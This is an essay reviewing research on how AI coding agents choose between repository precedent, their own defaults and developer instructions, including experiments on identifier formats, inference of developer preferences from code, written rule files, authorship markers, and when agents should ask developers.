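Code that nobody has read can still guide the next agent that works on the repository. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 5,625 trials to see what agents do when existing code, their own defaults and new instructions conflict. One choice they studied was whether an endpoint returns identifiers as numbers or as text, as in the shop example.

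The researchers built a small task-management program in Python. It had three endpoints for tasks (create, update and list) and three for projects, each in its own file. The agent had to add an endpoint that fetches a single task. The study covered six implementation choices, each with two options, and the hidden tests accepted either option.

| Choice | Agents' default | Other option |
|---|---|---|
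| Identifier format | 1 | "1" |
| Field names | project_id | projectId |
| True-or-false fields | completed | is_completed |
| Shape of the response | The data alone | The data inside an outer "data" object |
| Item not found | Return the error on the spot | Raise it for a central handler |
| Priority labels | Look them up in a table | Chain of "if" statements |

The four agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex. Each agent worked on each version of the program 15 times, starting from a fresh copy each time.

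To find the defaults, the researchers removed all six endpoints. The agents made the same choice in 359 of 360 runs, and returned numeric identifiers in all 60 runs that tested the identifier format. Each default is the most direct way to write the code. Returning the stored number, for example, needs no conversion. When all six endpoints were present and used the other option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs.

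### Which files agents follow

Most repositories are less uniform, so Zhu and colleagues also varied how many files used a designated alternative. For five of the six choices, the alternative was the option agents don't choose by default.

| Files using the alternative | All six choices, task files | All six choices, project files | Text identifiers, task files |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0 of 60 |
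| One | 21% | 0% | 13 of 59 |
| Two | 49% | 0% | 49 of 60 |
| Three | 96% | 4% | 60 of 60 |

The pooled figures slightly overstate how easily existing code overcomes a default, because they include priority labels, where the alternative was already the default. Without priority labels, the rates for one and two task files fall to about 16% and 44%.

Project files had little influence on agents even though they were in the agents' context. Sonnet had the project files in its context in all 45 runs where it worked on identifiers and at least one project file used text. It explicitly discussed the conflicting formats in 22 of those runs and still followed the task files every time.

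Where an example appears could matter more than how many examples there are. In tests where two of the three task files returned text, gpt-6-sol wrote code that returned text in none of 15 runs when those two were the create and update files, and in all 15 when they were the update and list files. The researchers don't explain the influence of the list file. Perhaps agents use it as a template because listing tasks is the existing operation most like fetching one.

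These trials don't quite cover the shop's invoices endpoint, because the shop has no invoice code that could contradict the orders endpoint. In the trials, whenever only the project files used the alternative, the task files contradicted them. A numeric invoices endpoint also wouldn't show whether the agent had copied anything, since numbers are the default.

### The same test in open-source repositories

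Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in four open-source programs written in Python, Go and TypeScript. They rewrote the existing code to use one pattern or the other and asked agents to add an endpoint. For error handling, all 945 runs that passed the tests and could be classified followed the pattern in the code for the same resource. The pattern used for the other resource made no detectable difference.

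In 355 of 417 successful runs (85%), the response had the same shape as in the existing code for the same resource. In 207 of those 355 runs, the existing code returned the data alone, as agents do by default. When the existing code used the outer "data" object, 148 of 210 runs (70%) did too. Sonnet copied the object in all 15 runs in one repository without code for a second resource, but in none of 30 runs in the Go program. Existing code is therefore a strong influence, but a less complete one than the 359 of 360 result suggests.

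### New instructions against old code

To test whether a developer can redirect an agent, the researchers made all six endpoints contradict a target, such as text identifiers. Without guidance, none of the 60 runs met the target. With a written rule that named the target and gave it priority over existing code, 59 runs met it and passed the tests. With only a code snippet showing the target, 38 runs did so, and with both the rule and the snippet, all 60 did.

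Most of the failures to follow the snippet were Sonnet's. Given a line of code that returned text identifiers, Sonnet wrote numeric identifiers in all 15 runs, while gpt-6-sol wrote text identifiers in all 15. Sonnet may have treated the snippet as an illustration and the repository as the standard to follow.

A rule worked equally well whether it was in the task description or in the instruction file that the agent's software loads automatically (CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, AGENTS.md for Codex). In the open-source programs, a rule in that file raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. All these rules included a statement that they took priority, so the experiment doesn't show how well a plain instruction like "use text identifiers" would work when the existing code does otherwise.

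### Following code without inferring a wish

An agent may copy the numeric format to match neighbouring endpoints, because a program that calls several endpoints is simpler if they all use one format. It may also copy the format because it infers that the developers prefer numbers. The first reason holds even if it is clear that nobody ever considered the format.

Zhu and colleagues can't tell these reasons apart because they measured only what agents wrote, not what agents believed about anyone's preferences. In all the trials on existing code, they also told agents to follow its conventions. Their results therefore show how agents identify a convention when asked to follow one, but not how often agents would copy without being asked. Many projects give contributors the same instruction, so the setting is realistic, but an agent can follow it without forming any view of what the developers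 want.

Some results fit template-copying better than inference about what the developer wants. When the update file and one other file returned text, gpt-6-sol behaved completely differently depending on whether the other was the create file or the list file, though the team's preference presumably doesn't depend on that. Sonnet followed old, unexplained code over a snippet the developer had just put in the task, though the snippet seems better evidence of her current wishes.

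The researchers also didn't vary whether a person or an AI had supposedly written the existing code. A follow-up could keep the code identical but tell some agents that a developer chose the text format after a discussion, and others that an agent wrote the code and nobody read it. Agents that infer what developers want should copy the format more often when they are told it was discussed, while agents that copy only for consistency should do so equally often in both cases.

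The agent's reason for following existing code matters once the agent does more than add a matching endpoint. Consistency is a good reason to return numbers from the next orders endpoint, but it doesn't justify telling a colleague that the team prefers numbers, or objecting when she tries text in a separate part of the program that nothing else depends on yet.

### Preferences in the state of a repository

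There is a respectable theory behind the stronger inference. Shah and colleagues turned their idea that people's surroundings reflect their preferences into an algorithm that simulates the past. For each set of preferences a person might have, it considers all the histories that could have led to the present state and adds up their probabilities:

P(state given preferences) = sum of P(history given preferences) over all histories that end in that state

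A basket of apples beside an apple tree is likely if Alice wants apples and unlikely if she doesn't, so the algorithm infers that she wants them. If the algorithm assumes that Alice has been acting for longer in a room with an intact vase, it assigns a higher probability to her caring about the vase.

All of this assumes that the histories consist of Alice's actions. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* makes the same assumption in its version, which maps each state to the actions a human could have taken to reach it. Shah and colleagues tested one object that moves by itself, a toy train. The algorithm put no weight on the train's position, because its model of the train's motion accounted for the position without Alice. They also acknowledge that the method misses people's preferences for things nobody arranged, such as oxygen in the atmosphere.

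Numeric identifiers in agent-written code are more like the train than the apples. Suppose a person decides the format in a share h of cases and an agent uses its default in the rest. Then:

P(numbers given preference) = h × P(person picks numbers given preference) + (1 − h) × P(agent writes numbers)

The last term does not depend on the team's preference. As an invented example, suppose people pick their team's preferred format 90% of the time, and an agent without instructions or examples writes numbers 99% of the time. The table gives the likelihood ratio, as in the model for merges, for code that contains numbers and for code that contains text.

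| Share of cases a person decides (h) | Numbers, as evidence the team prefers numbers | Text, as evidence the team prefers text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If an agent starts with a 0.70 probability that the team prefers numbers, finding numbers in the code raises it to 0.95 when people decide every case, but only to 0.72 when they decide one in ten. An agent that applies the theory without asking who shaped the code is in effect assuming that people decided every case.

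Even a person's choice can be hard to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that people act on false beliefs, so a few observed choices often fit several sets of preferences. A developer who used numbers for identifiers may have preferred numbers, or may have wrongly believed that the identifiers would stay short.

### Learning from merged changes

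In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) look for preferences in a repository's history instead of its present state. Their agent reads the description of an old change and tries to implement it without seeing how the project did. It then compares its attempt with the merged diff and records the differences as reusable "skills", such as which internal functions to call or how maintainers like errors handled. Later comparisons can revise or remove a skill. The agent then uses the accumulated skills on new tasks.

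The method treats each merged diff as a human expert's accepted solution. That was reasonable in the one repository tested, an internal project where experts had reviewed and approved every commit. The agent learned skills from 24 changes and then attempted seven later ones. In the best set-up, the files it edited overlapped 80% with those in the real change, compared with 61% without the skills.

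The results for style are less encouraging. In the one set-up the paper breaks down by criterion, AI judges found the agent's logic closer to the real change with the skills in 50% of comparisons and without them in 25%. For code style, they favoured the agent without the skills, by 38% to 27%. Neither difference is firm, because there were only seven tasks. The judges also measured resemblance to the code the project had merged, and nobody asked the maintainers what they preferred.

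Li and colleagues plan to extend the method to public repositories, where a merged diff may be another agent's work that nobody read. The learning agent would then learn from it as if an expert had written it. The design happens to offer some protection, because the agent learns only from differences. If both agents write numbers by default, for example, it has nothing to learn. But if the other agent had an unusual habit, the learning agent could record it as a maintainer's preference.

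### One default in three files

Suppose an agent uses numeric identifiers in the shop's endpoint for listing orders, and the developer merges it without noticing the format. Two more agents copy the format when they add endpoints for creating and updating orders. A fourth agent, asked for an endpoint that fetches a single order, then finds three files for the same resource that all use numeric identifiers. In the experiment, agents nearly always followed the existing code in that situation.

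To the fourth agent, this looks like a convention, and in the sense of a regular pattern it is one. As evidence of what the developer wants, the three files are worth no more than the first. The likelihood ratio for all three is a product:

ratio for file 1 × ratio for file 2, given file 1 × ratio for file 3, given files 1 and 2

If the second agent copies whatever is in the first file, it is equally likely to write numbers whether or not the developer wants them, so the second and third factors are both 1. The first factor is also 1, because the first agent used its default and nobody examined it. The probability therefore stays at its prior of 0.70. If three developers had chosen numbers independently, with a factor of 2 for each choice, the product would be 8 and the probability would rise to 0.95.

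The agents in the experiment had the same defaults, even though their models came from two companies. Three of them working separately would probably all have written numbers, so the three files wouldn't count as independent evidence even if nobody had copied anything.

*Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoNorm, a tool that avoids part of this double counting. It proposes conventions from existing code, searches for counterexamples, and gives less weight to examples that share an origin. In Jinja, a Python templating library, the functions for finding a minimum and a maximum behave alike on empty input, but RepoNorm doesn't count them as two independent examples because both use the same helper function.

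Copying by coding agents can be harder to trace. If an agent reads a file and writes fresh code in the same format, the two files may share no helper function and few identical lines. Agents often write fresh code even when they could reuse existing code. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that over successive tasks, agents' reuse of their own earlier code fell from 83.9% to 69.1%, even though they had seen that code. When an agent rewrites a formatting function each time instead of calling a shared one, it makes one formatting choice look like several separate ones.

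The copies can still create a reason to keep the format. Once the mobile app expects numbers from three endpoints, the developer may reasonably want the fourth to return numbers too. But her reason would be consistency with the other endpoints, which gives the next agent no reason to use numbers in a new program.

### Departures from the default

This suggests that a departure from agents' usual default is better evidence of human direction than the default itself, though nobody seems to have tested this inference. In the example with h = 0.1, seeing numbers barely changes the estimate, but seeing text raises the probability that the team prefers text from 0.30 to 0.69. An agent working without other guidance would almost never have written text, so somebody probably asked for it.

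If that's right, counting files can lead an agent to ignore the best evidence it has. Suppose the shop's developer insisted on text in one orders endpoint and never looked at the other two, which return numbers. In the experiment, when one of three task files used text, agents returned text in only 13 of 59 runs. That was sensible because they had been told to follow conventions, but in the shop it would discard the only format a person had chosen.

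The agent may also have copied a departure from elsewhere, a framework may require it, or the code may come from an older model with different defaults. As with the numeric files, only the first departure counts, since later agents may just have copied it. A team could find out what its current agent does by default by removing the relevant examples and running the same task several times, as Zhu and colleagues did.

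### Written rules and their origins

Written rules have the best experimental support of any remedy, at least for getting agents to comply. But few projects have many rules to follow. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active repositories and found that 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file in the main folder.

A rule in such a file isn't necessarily a person's decision either. About a third of these projects' instructions showed signs that they came from a generator or tool, shared text with other projects, or were created in a commit marked as AI-assisted. In 11.5%, the opening line was the one Claude Code writes when asked to create the file. These signs don't show which rules a person read, and developers had edited about four in five sets of instructions after creating them.

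The unread default can also spread this way. If the shop's developer asks an agent to write an instruction file from the existing code, the agent might find three endpoints that return numeric identifiers and write "return identifiers as numbers". Later agents would then follow a rule that no person had considered, probably even more faithfully than they had followed the code.

RepoNorm labels each norm as required, recommended or merely observed in the code, which at least keeps a pattern from being mistaken for a requirement. The "observed" label would suit the shop's numbers. With RepoNorm's guidance, a DeepSeek model met 49% of requirements such as adding tests or changelog entries, compared with 34% without it. In a sample of the norms RepoNorm supplied, 86% were correct, but only as descriptions of the repository. Developers could review uncertain norms on a web page, but the coding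 experiments didn't use it, so they don't show whether developers would approve patterns as carelessly as they approve code.

### Recorded reasons

When a rule includes its reason, a later agent can tell when it stops applying. "Return numbers because the old mobile app can't read text" no longer holds once the old app is gone, but without the reason, the rule might stay in force for years. In Zarzycki's study, a language model labeled 74.0% of the directives as giving no reason.

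Developers sometimes explain their choices when a tool disagrees with them. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified 17,500 comments from the review agent CodeRabbit that developers had rejected. In 23.7% of cases, the developer had deliberately accepted a less than ideal implementation, and in 18.3% the suggestion went against personal preference. In one case, CodeRabbit suggested fuller error handling, but the developer wanted to keep a prototype simple. A later agent that saw only the code might conclude that the team dislikes error handling, while one that also read the discussion would know to reconsider once the prototype becomes a product.

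An agent can also write a convincing reason for a choice it made by default, but the developer shares that reason only if she reads it and agrees.

### Authorship markers

A coding agent could give earlier agents' defaults less weight if commits reliably showed which code those agents wrote, but they don't. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compares its own search of commits with AIDev's count of PRs, and either record alone misses most of the work of Codex or Claude Code. Codex appears in 814,522 PRs but left only 843 traces in commits, while Claude Code appears in only 5,137 PRs but left 850,157 traces in commits.

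Some of the gaps are deliberate. Users can turn off Claude Code's co-author line, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that they can also change the prefix Codex gives the branches it creates. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of repositories with rules about commit messages forbid crediting an AI, about twice the share that require it. For PRs, however, more projects require disclosure than forbid it.

Even if markers showed whether a person or an agent wrote each line, a later agent still couldn't tell which choices were deliberate. An agent may have used text identifiers because the developer asked for them, and a person may have typed numeric ones from habit. It would be more useful to mark the choice itself, for example as "requested by the developer" or "agent's default, not discussed".

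### Asking the developer

Shah and colleagues suggested that a robot might use its inferences to find conflicts with its instructions and then ask Alice about them. In the shop's case, the agent would treat the three numeric files as a reason to ask rather than as the answer. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) explain the drawback in *From Delegation to Action Approval*: a question interrupts the developer, while a wrong assumption may create work later.

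If a question takes the developer two minutes and changing the format after a year would take an eight-hour day, asking is worthwhile when there is more than about a 0.4% chance that she wants text. But few choices take that long to reverse, and many would take less time to change than to ask about.

So the agent has to choose its questions well. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that compares several generated programs asks many unnecessary ones. CONTRA generates a program for each possible answer and checks whether the programs behave differently. A question about the identifier format would presumably pass that check, because one program returns the number 4182 and the other returns the string "4182". A question about whether to write a new helper function or use an existing one would not pass,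 because both programs return the same thing, even though later agents may copy that choice too.

The developer also needs to have an answer. In the *SWE-Clar* (2026) benchmark, agents question a client before building software, and the client is another AI system that answers from a complete list of requirements. The shop's developer has no such list and may pick numbers without thinking when asked "numbers or text?", so the agent should remind her of JavaScript's problem with very large numbers.

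Too many questions could also lead developers to answer without thinking. In Wu and colleagues' survey, even among developers who said they checked all or most of their agents' code with care, 61% frequently let one or more kinds of action through, such as running a command, with little scrutiny. A quick "yes" to a question about identifiers might be as weak a sign of endorsement as an unread merge. If the developer does think about the question, the agent should save her answer and her reason where later agents will find them, so that the fifth agent has better guidance than four matching files.
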